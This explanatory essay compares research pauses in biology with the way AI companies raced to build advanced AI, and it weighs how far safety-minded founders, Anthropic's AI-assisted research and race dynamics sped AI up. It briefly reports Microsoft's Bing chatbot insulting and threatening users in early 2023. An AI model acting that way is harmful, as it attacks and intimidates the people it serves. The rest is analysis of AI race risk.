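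Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, was not satisfied. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Under the second condition, a lenient official could find that hardly any experiment threatens society, while a nervous one could find that any work on a human pathogen might. The five-year penalty gives scientists a reason to be nervous too, especially if Schuerger and colleagues are right that experimental results are often unpredictable. To try to limit this caution, the policy excludes outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely.

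The suspensions continued under the new policy. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects remained on hold in September, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that the pause also covered antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. One passage of the policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, though another allows 180. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the research as paused and listed no guidance from the NIH.

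By then 40 projects had been waiting for about 16 months, a total of 53 project-years, which is already more than the estimate for the whole 2014 pause. If universities take until the 180-day deadline in January 2027 to set up their review committees, and the federal body then takes its full 90 days, some projects could wait until April 2027, 21 months after their suspension. Projects on tuberculosis drugs are delayed as long as those on bird flu, so much of this delay has provided very little protection against a pandemic.

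### Scientists' warnings or Covid-19?

The 2014 pause came soon after the scientists' warnings, but also after the accidents at the CDC and the NIH. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who attended the Cambridge meeting, told Undark that a "huge luck element" had drawn attention to it. The warnings had been public since 2012 without halting funding, so the accidents probably determined the timing of the pause.

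By the end of 2017 the government had heard the scientists' case, commissioned its assessment and resumed funding the research. The 2025 restrictions came instead from Covid-19 and the suspicion that a laboratory in Wuhan, which had used NIH money to study coronaviruses, might have caused it. COSSA's *NIH Suspends Gain of Function Research* links the 2025 suspensions to Republican complaints that began with the pandemic. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky had made ending federal funding a priority and repeatedly introduced bills for an independent reviewer. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the 2026 policy fulfilled a pledge from his confirmation hearing. The day after its release, Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the bird flu studies, appeared before a Senate committee. Zdan (2026), in *Fauci Hearing Brings Renewed Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function Research*, reported that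 the hearing drew fresh attention to such experiments.

Both parties, however, have supported tighter oversight. Paul's proposal for an independent panel won bipartisan support in a Senate committee in September 2024, and the Biden administration had tightened the rules that May after advice from the government's biosecurity board.

The scientists' warnings also affected what the politicians did. The seven outcomes in the 2026 ban are nearly the same as seven that the US government listed in 2012, when it first wrote rules for research that someone could misuse. That list drew on years of discussion among biologists. But in 2012 an experiment on the list triggered a review, not a ban, and the rules covered only 15 especially dangerous agents and toxins, which did not include the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The 2025 order used similar wording for every pathogen, which made studying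 drug resistance look dangerous. Treatment Action Group found that 12 of the suspended tuberculosis awards fell under the item on resistance.

The warnings do not seem to have been enough to cause the later restrictions, but they gave officials a vocabulary to use once the pandemic had created demand for restrictions. Someone who publishes a list of worrying experiments cannot control how a later government uses it. Without the list, the government might have written better rules or cruder ones.

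### Who decides when to stop

| Pause | Who decided | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Researchers | Some gene-splicing experiments | 7 months |
| 2012–13 | Researchers | Experiments on H5N1 transmission | About a year, planned as 60 days |
| 2014–17 | US government | New funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS research | 38 months |
| From 2025 | US government | Federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain of function | Over 18 months by late November 2026 |

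The pauses that researchers chose were shorter than the government's and stopped fewer harmless experiments. The researchers knew which experiments worried them and could describe them precisely. The government's definitions covered low-risk flu studies in 2014 and tuberculosis research in 2025. In 2025, officials had better information because their own staff had sorted the projects, but they overruled the staff.

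Researchers also had a strong interest in starting again. In both 1975 and 2013, the people who declared that the pause could end also wanted to do the experiments. Lipsitch and his allies were not reassured by what happened in 2013. A company that sets its own terms, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, is in the same position as the researchers. It can be precise about what it stops, but it also decides when it has stopped for long enough. Government officials have the opposite incentive. An official who restarts a project will be blamed if something goes wrong, but is unlikely to be blamed for a treatment that arrives two years late. This may be one reason the imposed pauses lasted so long.

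Four pauses are too few to prove that their length depended on who made the decision. Governments tend to step in when scientists disagree, as they did in 2014, when hundreds signed statements on each side. Researchers who broadly agree can arrange a short pause by themselves. The length may therefore depend more on how divided the field was.

Voluntary pauses and pauses imposed by funders also reach different people. Berg's committee appealed to scientists everywhere, whoever paid them, and the flu researchers of 2012 worked in several countries. A voluntary pause can cross borders but depends on everyone's cooperation, which is easier to get from a dozen laboratories than from thousands. A funder can stop people who disagree, but only if they need its money. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, though it warns that ignoring this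 advice could affect their chances of getting federal money later.

The work done during a pause also matters. During the 1974 pause, biologists prepared rules that let most work continue, and the NIH could loosen those rules as evidence came in. The 2014 pause also ended with a review system, but the scientists who used it found it slow and obscure. The 2025 suspensions began before the government had written a policy, which took it more than a year. The American Society for Microbiology and other scientific societies warned in a letter that the suspensions could drive researchers out of the field. It is too early to know how many have left.

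The gene-splicing guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026 the NIH proposed to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards, and promised in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to remove "red tape for low-risk research".

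## Would advanced AI have come as soon without safety-minded founders?

Researchers can at least estimate how long a pause delayed a technology, because a pause has a beginning and an end. The founders of the AI companies mostly built things instead of pausing, so whether they sped AI up depends on when other people would have built the same things.

People usually credit safety-minded people with four contributions: early money for general AI research, the bet on ever larger language models, a way of training models with human feedback, and the release of ChatGPT. Safety-minded people helped with all four, though always alongside colleagues with other motives.

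### Causes that owed nothing to safety

The modern AI boom began with an image-recognition contest in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Given five guesses per picture, it was wrong about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. They trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Sutskever and Hinton later became known for worrying about AI, but there is no sign that worry motivated this work.

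Large companies reacted quickly. Google, which had started its own neural network team in 2011, outbid Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind for the three men's new company. Facebook opened an AI laboratory at the end of 2013.

In June 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. They were trying to improve machine translation. Earlier networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer compares all the words with one another at once. This approach suits graphics chips and makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text.

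Meanwhile, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The group gives a range of four- to sixfold. At fivefold a year, computing power doubles about every five months. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

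The supply of chips grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The leading companies were able to grow faster because they had a small share of the world's AI chips and plenty of new money to buy more. Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years, after which they could not grow much faster than total chip production. It adds that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

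Most of this money comes from companies that sell advertising, software and cloud computing. They would have kept buying faster chips even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence. But chip sales surged in the year after ChatGPT's release, so some of the spending was probably a result of what OpenAI did.

### Who else was close

| Contribution | Date | Nearest alternatives |
|---|---|---|
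| DeepMind, a company aiming at general AI | 2010 | Google's neural network team, 2011; Facebook's laboratory, 2013 |
| GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters | February 2019 | Nvidia, 8.3 billion, August 2019; Google, 11 billion, October 2019 |
| GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters | May 2020 | Microsoft, 17 billion, February 2020; Huawei, 200 billion, April 2021 |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human feedback | January 2022 | Anthropic, April 2022; DeepMind, September 2022 |
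| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Character.AI, September 2022; Google's Bard, March 2023 |

In 2010, few investors other than DeepMind's first backers would fund its kind of research, but Google and Facebook were soon paying for similar work with narrower aims. When DeepMind announced in January 2016 that its program had beaten a professional at the board game Go, Facebook also had a Go program, but it played only as well as a strong amateur. DeepMind was slower than OpenAI to commit to language models, which turned out to be the quickest route to general systems. In a 2025 book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into them because of GPT-3. By then it had hired Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher from OpenAI, who brought a memo arguing for this.

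The bet on large language models is the decision most likely to have changed when advanced AI arrived. Alec Radford built the first GPT at OpenAI in 2018, apparently without any safety motive. Dario Amodei began working with him partly for safety reasons. Amodei's team wanted to train AI on human preferences, which required a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. GPT-1 was too weak for this, so they made it bigger.

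Hao reports that Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when doctoral students at top universities considered ten a luxury. Some colleagues doubted that this would work, and others thought it more responsible to scale up gradually. In January 2020, Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic published "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), data and computing power. Researchers at Baidu had reported similar regularities in December 2017, so the idea was available to others, but Baidu did not use it to build anything like GPT-3.

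Other companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, were also building larger language models. The largest model grew from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion a year later. At that pace, someone would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in about January 2021, eight months after GPT-3 came out. But Nvidia and Microsoft were partly following GPT-2, so without OpenAI the delay would have been longer than eight months.

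Hao thinks nobody else was ready to make such a bet. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders turned down similar requests. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a technology without specifying what it would be used for.

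In a 2025 essay, Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run a training programme for AI safety researchers, used Hao's reporting to argue that Anthropic's leading researchers had in effect been "moderate accelerationists". He guesses that a product like ChatGPT came at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

"At least a few years" seems too confident. Google may have refused Dean's plan, but it published a language model with 540 billion parameters in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. DeepMind had trained one with 280 billion by the end of 2020. A delay of several years assumes that neither would have tried to build such a model without the example of GPT-3. That is possible, and Hao's account of DeepMind supports it, but Google already had the transformer, the chips and employees asking for a giant model, so it was not far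 from building one.

Delaying GPT-3 would also not have delayed everything after it by the same amount. Chips would have kept getting cheaper, so whoever eventually built a giant model could have started with one bigger than GPT-3. People at OpenAI called this a "hardware overhang" and cited it as a reason to start early, because they thought gradual progress would be safer than a sudden jump. Ellen objects that training large models also increases demand for chips, so manufacturers make more of them. If that is right, less unused hardware would have built up without OpenAI, and the field would have caught up more slowly.

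### Human feedback and ChatGPT

A language model fresh from its first stage of training continues a text in a plausible way, but it may not answer the question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is one way to make it more helpful:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
2. A second model learns to predict their choices.
3. The language model then practises, adjusting itself to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

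Paul Christiano led much of the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a basic solution that researchers had to get working before they could tackle harder problems of controlling AI. After OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, some people in AI safety began to wonder whether their field had supplied what the product needed to become so successful.

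Christiano answered them in January 2023, arguing that RLHF had not mattered much commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF once it did matter. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

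Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he put its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also said no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he did not count because many of the same people worked there.

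Christiano replied that much else had changed since GPT-3. The underlying model had improved, and OpenAI had made ChatGPT free and easy to use. OpenAI had also released two versions of an earlier model, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. He thought the difference between them was modest. He also thought ChatGPT caused a sensation because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that people would have found out anyway by the time GPT-4 appeared.

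Within weeks, Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to provide new evidence when it insulted and threatened its users. Some participants guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a commercial product. Another participant thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, and nobody in the debate knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it.

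Habryka was nearly right about other laboratories. DeepMind had described a chatbot trained with RLHF in September 2022, but one of the project's leaders, Irving, had worked on the method at OpenAI. As late as October 2023, Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023) described Cohere, a previously sceptical AI company, as trying hard to hire engineers who could build such a system. So the method spread slowly, and at first largely through people who had worked together. This suggests RLHF might have come a year or more later without them. But we can't infer from this how long a good chatbot would have taken, because companies could have made one by imitation.

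Several companies already had chatbots before ChatGPT. Google had been developing one since about 2020 but did not offer it freely to the public. Two of its creators left and launched Character.AI, which opened to users in September 2022. Meta released a chatbot in August 2022, and Anthropic was keeping the first Claude for research. OpenAI's contribution was to offer a good chatbot to everyone for free, a few months before someone else probably would have.

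Christiano and Habryka ended the argument closer than they had seemed. Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano could accept that figure. He thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought it was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into general AI and to have three to five times the usual effect there.

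The $10 billion figure dates from before most of the boom, and it is far too low if ChatGPT caused even a small part of today's spending. But Christiano's suggestion to ask how much spending moved forward, and by how long, still seems right. If some other chatbot would have started the boom in the spring or summer of 2023, ChatGPT brought a vast amount of spending forward by several months.

Christiano also conceded that safety-minded people had more plausibly done harm by helping to train large language models in the first place than by working on RLHF.

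### What the answer depends on

Suppose a group supplies a share *s* of frontier AI effort. If other people would have supplied a fraction *r* of that share had the group not existed, total effort would have been lower by a fraction *s*(1 − *r*).

Suppose safety-minded people supplied 30 percent of the effort over ten years. Nobody has measured this share, so it is an assumption, as are the values of *r* below. Converting lost effort into lost time requires another assumption, about how progress depends on effort. Progress might be proportional to effort, or it might rise only with the square root of effort, since doubling the number of researchers and chips rarely doubles the results.

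| Fraction replaced (*r*) | Effort lost | Delay if progress is proportional to effort | Delay if progress follows the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 51 months | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 15% | 21 months | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 6% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 3% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1 | 0% | None | None |

Much of the participants' disagreement is about *r*. Christiano told Habryka that he tended to think fundamentals mattered more, while Habryka thought events were more contingent. In these terms, Christiano believes *r* is high, while Ellen, who thinks no other company was prepared to train on that scale, believes it is low.

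The value also depends on who we imagine had never existed. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, excluding those that reason at length before answering, shows OpenAI in the lead in May 2024, Anthropic in June, Google in September, Anthropic in October and Google again in December. Without Anthropic's two models, OpenAI's May record would have stood 96 days longer and Google's September record 50 days longer. Some of these lead changes may not be real, because the scores are uncertain, but the table suggests that other companies would replace most of what Anthropic does within months.

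However, Google's AI now comes from a laboratory under Demis Hassabis, and OpenAI's founders also said they feared AI. If we remove only Anthropic, with an assumed 20 percent of the effort, and others replace 90 percent of its work (*r* = 0.9), the loss is 2 percent of the total effort. If we remove all three companies, with an assumed 70 percent of the effort and an *r* of 0.5, the loss is 35 percent. The same person could reasonably believe both numbers. Defenders of Anthropic usually have the smaller one in mind, while critics of the whole movement usually have the larger.

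Companies outside this community keep up fairly well. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best openly available model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as capable in cybersecurity as the leading closed models had been six or seven months earlier. In January 2025 another Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a model that reasoned step by step, four months after OpenAI first showed one. But following is easier once someone else has shown that an approach works, so a six-month gap does not mean that the followers would have got there six months later on their own.

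The formula has two other weaknesses. It treats all effort as interchangeable, although money and chips are easy to replace and the willingness to risk training GPT-3 may not have been. Also, *r* can be negative, because if a group's success drew rivals into the field, removing the group would also remove the rivals' extra effort.

### Anthropic's speed in 2026

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. This is weaker evidence than it looks that a safety-minded company has sped up AI, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past.

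METR based the published part of its estimate on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and then returned to its old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

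METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed the change mainly to AI's help with research, but thought factors unrelated to AI had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. According to Brinsa, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said it was hard to know exactly how much AI had sped up the company's research.

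In informal polls, staff estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could fit with models improving only twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two to four requires three units from better methods. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the output of new methods without more computing power takes nine times the labour.

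Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten for today because good ideas get harder to find over time. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain, and METR itself gave the polls little weight. She also thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set out in its safety policy. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

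None of this compares the world with one that has no Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds METR's warning that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that starts slowly can double its pace by catching up, without advancing the frontier.

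The main cause is not unique to Anthropic either. Any company with strong models can use them for research, and OpenAI would presumably be doing so if Anthropic had never existed. Progress across the field had also accelerated earlier, in 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning at several companies.

Still, if Anthropic is ahead, its speed affects when the most capable models arrive. Suppose its nearest rival is three months behind and improving at 1.5 times the old pace, while Anthropic improves at twice the old pace. After a year, the rival would be seven months behind. Removing Anthropic would then set the frontier back by seven months instead of three, even if nobody else changed speed. Such a gap could matter a great deal if AI research keeps accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found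 no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this acceleration over the next year.

A better argument that Anthropic speeds up the whole field is that its growth has raised the combined revenue of the frontier companies, which pays for more computing power. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calculates that this combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at an annual rate, eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. But many of Anthropic's customers would have bought a rival's product if Claude had not existed, so only part of its revenue is additional. Extra money also cannot speed up every company at once if chip factories are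 already producing all they can.

Anthropic's research methods probably help its rivals less than its sales figures do, because Anthropic redacted the details of those methods from METR's report. If the secrecy works, Anthropic speeds up other developers mainly by selling them coding tools and giving them a reason to hurry.

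## Do cautious leaders slow their rivals or make them hurry?

Rivals of a careful company near the front of a race can copy its safeguards, because safeguards appeal to recruits and customers. They can also hurry, because they do not want to lose. Amodei accepts that both happen and thinks the copying matters more, while critics such as Mowshowitz think the hurrying does.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has a fixed ability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

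| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and there is no disaster | 1 |
| A rival wins and there is no disaster | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster, whoever wins | 0 |

Enmity, written *e*, is how much a team minds a rival winning safely. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has an ability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, *e* is 0.6, and everyone knows these figures. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. If B lets A win, its expected payoff is only 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so B cuts its safety and overtakes. If A chooses 0.5, B would have to go below 0.2 to win. Its expected payoff from letting A win is also 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so B gains nothing by overtaking. A therefore chooses 0.5 and wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

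In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, capped at 1. If A's lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15, the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. If the lead stays at 0.3 but *e* falls to 0.3, A can be completely safe.

The effect of adding a team depends on its ability. A third team with an ability of 0.7 would cut A's lead to 0.1 and raise the chance of disaster to 83 percent. One with an ability of 0.4 would change nothing, and one with an ability of 1.4 would be far enough ahead to win in complete safety. On average, though, extra teams make races closer. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *e* is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 75 percent with three.

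Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information can also be harmful. In the same two-team race, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. It rises to 67 percent when both abilities are public, because teams that learn they are in a close race take very few precautions.

Both sides can find support in this model. A careful company with a long lead can be safe without losing the race, as Anthropic hopes to do, but a careful company that joins a close race usually makes the race more dangerous. The model also leaves out the effects Amodei is counting on, since no team in it can discover and publish a safeguard that is easy to adopt, and no customer or recruit rewards a team for being safe.

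### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simpler race. They recruited volunteers online, about 44 percent of them from South Africa, and analysed the choices of 338. The volunteers played in pairs, each acting as a company.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned a player 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so races averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied.

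Only winners, including those who tied, could lose everything they had earned. This risk rose in proportion to how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

These rules make small shortcuts very tempting. If both players choose safe development for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe development once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points. Even in the riskiest group, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so it yields about 99 points on average.

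Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The main findings come from analyses the researchers thought of afterwards.

A rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. If a player had just chosen safe development and the race was level, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds that the player would choose unsafe development in the next round by 80 to 90 percent. Falling behind seemed to matter too. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Being ahead did not have this effect on players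 who had just made an unsafe choice. The evidence about falling behind is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

A game like this can show that people tend to respond to a rival's shortcut by taking one themselves, even when nobody has told them to. Every player had a rival, however, so the game can't measure how much competition adds to the danger. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Like the mathematical model, the game had no customers or recruits, so it is a poor test of the race to the top. Players whose rivals had just been safe were more likely to switch to safe development themselves, which is mildly encouraging for Amodei because it suggests that a rival may copy restraint as well as recklessness.

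In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game, including versions with three to five players. Adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models chose unsafe development. This is weak evidence for or against Armstrong's prediction, because models that could recite the rules often lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs.

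### The safeguards that spread

AI companies have copied each other's safety policies fairly quickly. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, using an approach that METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would write such policies by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its policy that February, and xAI published a draft.

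OpenAI responded quickly, as Amodei's theory would predict. Meta and xAI took much longer and acted when a promise to governments fell due, so their actions are better evidence that diplomacy influences companies than that a rival's good example does.

The spread of safeguards between companies is harder to trace. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic first applied its third safety level, OpenAI took similar precautions against biological weapons for a new product. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or its models may have become capable enough to need them at about the same time.

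Government testing of AI models also spread. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let a US government institute test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026, under an administration that had previously put rapid innovation first.

The commitments have held up less well under pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly. Ten months later, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. Both companies made their caution depend partly on what their rivals did, much as the players in the experiment had. They were more willing to copy each other's documents and tests than to promise to stop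 while a competitor continued.

### The launches that rivals hurried

The clearest case of a cautious company making a rival hurry is from 2022, when Anthropic held back the first Claude for fear of speeding up the field. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had reached OpenAI, whose leaders decided to release one first. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If the report is right, holding Claude back did not prevent the race Anthropic feared, because rumours of it were enough to make OpenAI hurry. But the story rests largely on insiders' memories, and OpenAI had other reasons to release a chatbot.

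| Rival's move | Response |
|---|---|
| Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot, autumn 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November |
| ChatGPT | Google's managers declare a "code red" in December 2022; Google announces Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presents its Bing chatbot |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model, January 2025 | Altman says OpenAI will "pull up some releases" |
| Google's Gemini 3, November 2025 | Altman declares a "code red" in early December; OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 on 11 December |

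Some companies have wanted their rivals to hurry. In February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Microsoft's own haste did visible harm within days, when its chatbot threatened users.

Only the first row involves a company known for its caution. In the others, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google alarmed their rivals with products that worked well. This suggests that a leader makes others hurry by being ahead, whatever its attitude to safety. A cautious company that wins customers would presumably have the same effect. The dates also exaggerate how much time a scare can save. A model takes months to train, so an executive alarmed in December can bring its release forward by only a few weeks.

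### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic engineer, thinks the company makes its rivals hurry. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, which he made public on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) also tries to explain why well-meaning people would let this happen. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and left around the end of August 2026. He writes that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

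He accepts that the founders sincerely thought the world would be safer if the people developing AGI understood its risks and were willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. But people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good also have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They then need an exceptionally good reason to risk that lead, and can easily justify compromising on safety to protect it.

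Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first it was unsure whether to do any capabilities research. Later it wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

In the second half of his argument, Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors, above all Altman and OpenAI, because the company justifies its speed largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead. If a rival becomes more careful, the case for racing against it gets weaker, so it is more comfortable to regard the rival's safety measures as insincere. He says the same bias affects people's views of their own work. People who see themselves as altruists find it very painful to consider that their work might be doing harm, and he did not notice the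 extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

He lists three ways Anthropic has sped up the race. It has pushed the frontier forward itself. It has helped Chinese companies, which train their models on the output of better ones (distillation). And it has pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He is even more worried that Anthropic's hostility towards competitors and China has made agreements harder to reach.

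In the letter, Zarkesh also praises Anthropic's alignment research, its precedents for transparency, its work with politicians on regulation and its efforts to warn the public. He gives it a lot of credit for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next training run and moving researchers to safety work. He is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He thinks Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to do good and no longer needs to justify its existence with a low opinion of everyone else.

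Part of Amodei's second essay on pacing reads like an answer to Zarkesh, although Amodei published it the day before. He writes that the race to the top means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. That is the strategy's aim, but Zarkesh's complaint is about its effect on the people who believe in it. They could sincerely intend to lead by example and still find a reason, every time, not to fall behind.

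In Armstrong's model, *e* is fixed, whereas Zarkesh suggests that racing increases it. In the example with a lead of 0.3, raising *e* from 0.3 to 0.6 turns a completely safe race into one with an even chance of disaster.

But his explanation is hard to test, because Anthropic's staff would distrust OpenAI just as much if OpenAI deserved it. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and had first-hand reasons for leaving. Anthropic also delayed a training run within days of selling shares to the public, which is surprising if decisions that risk its lead are as hard to make as he says. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, notes that Zarkesh himself understands the history behind the distrust.

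### Critics inside and outside

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had publicly resigned before Zarkesh, in February of the same year. In a letter quoted by the business site VKTR, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The letter supports Zarkesh's argument only loosely, because Sharma was describing himself as well as the company and also mentioned a series of world crises. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

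On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.
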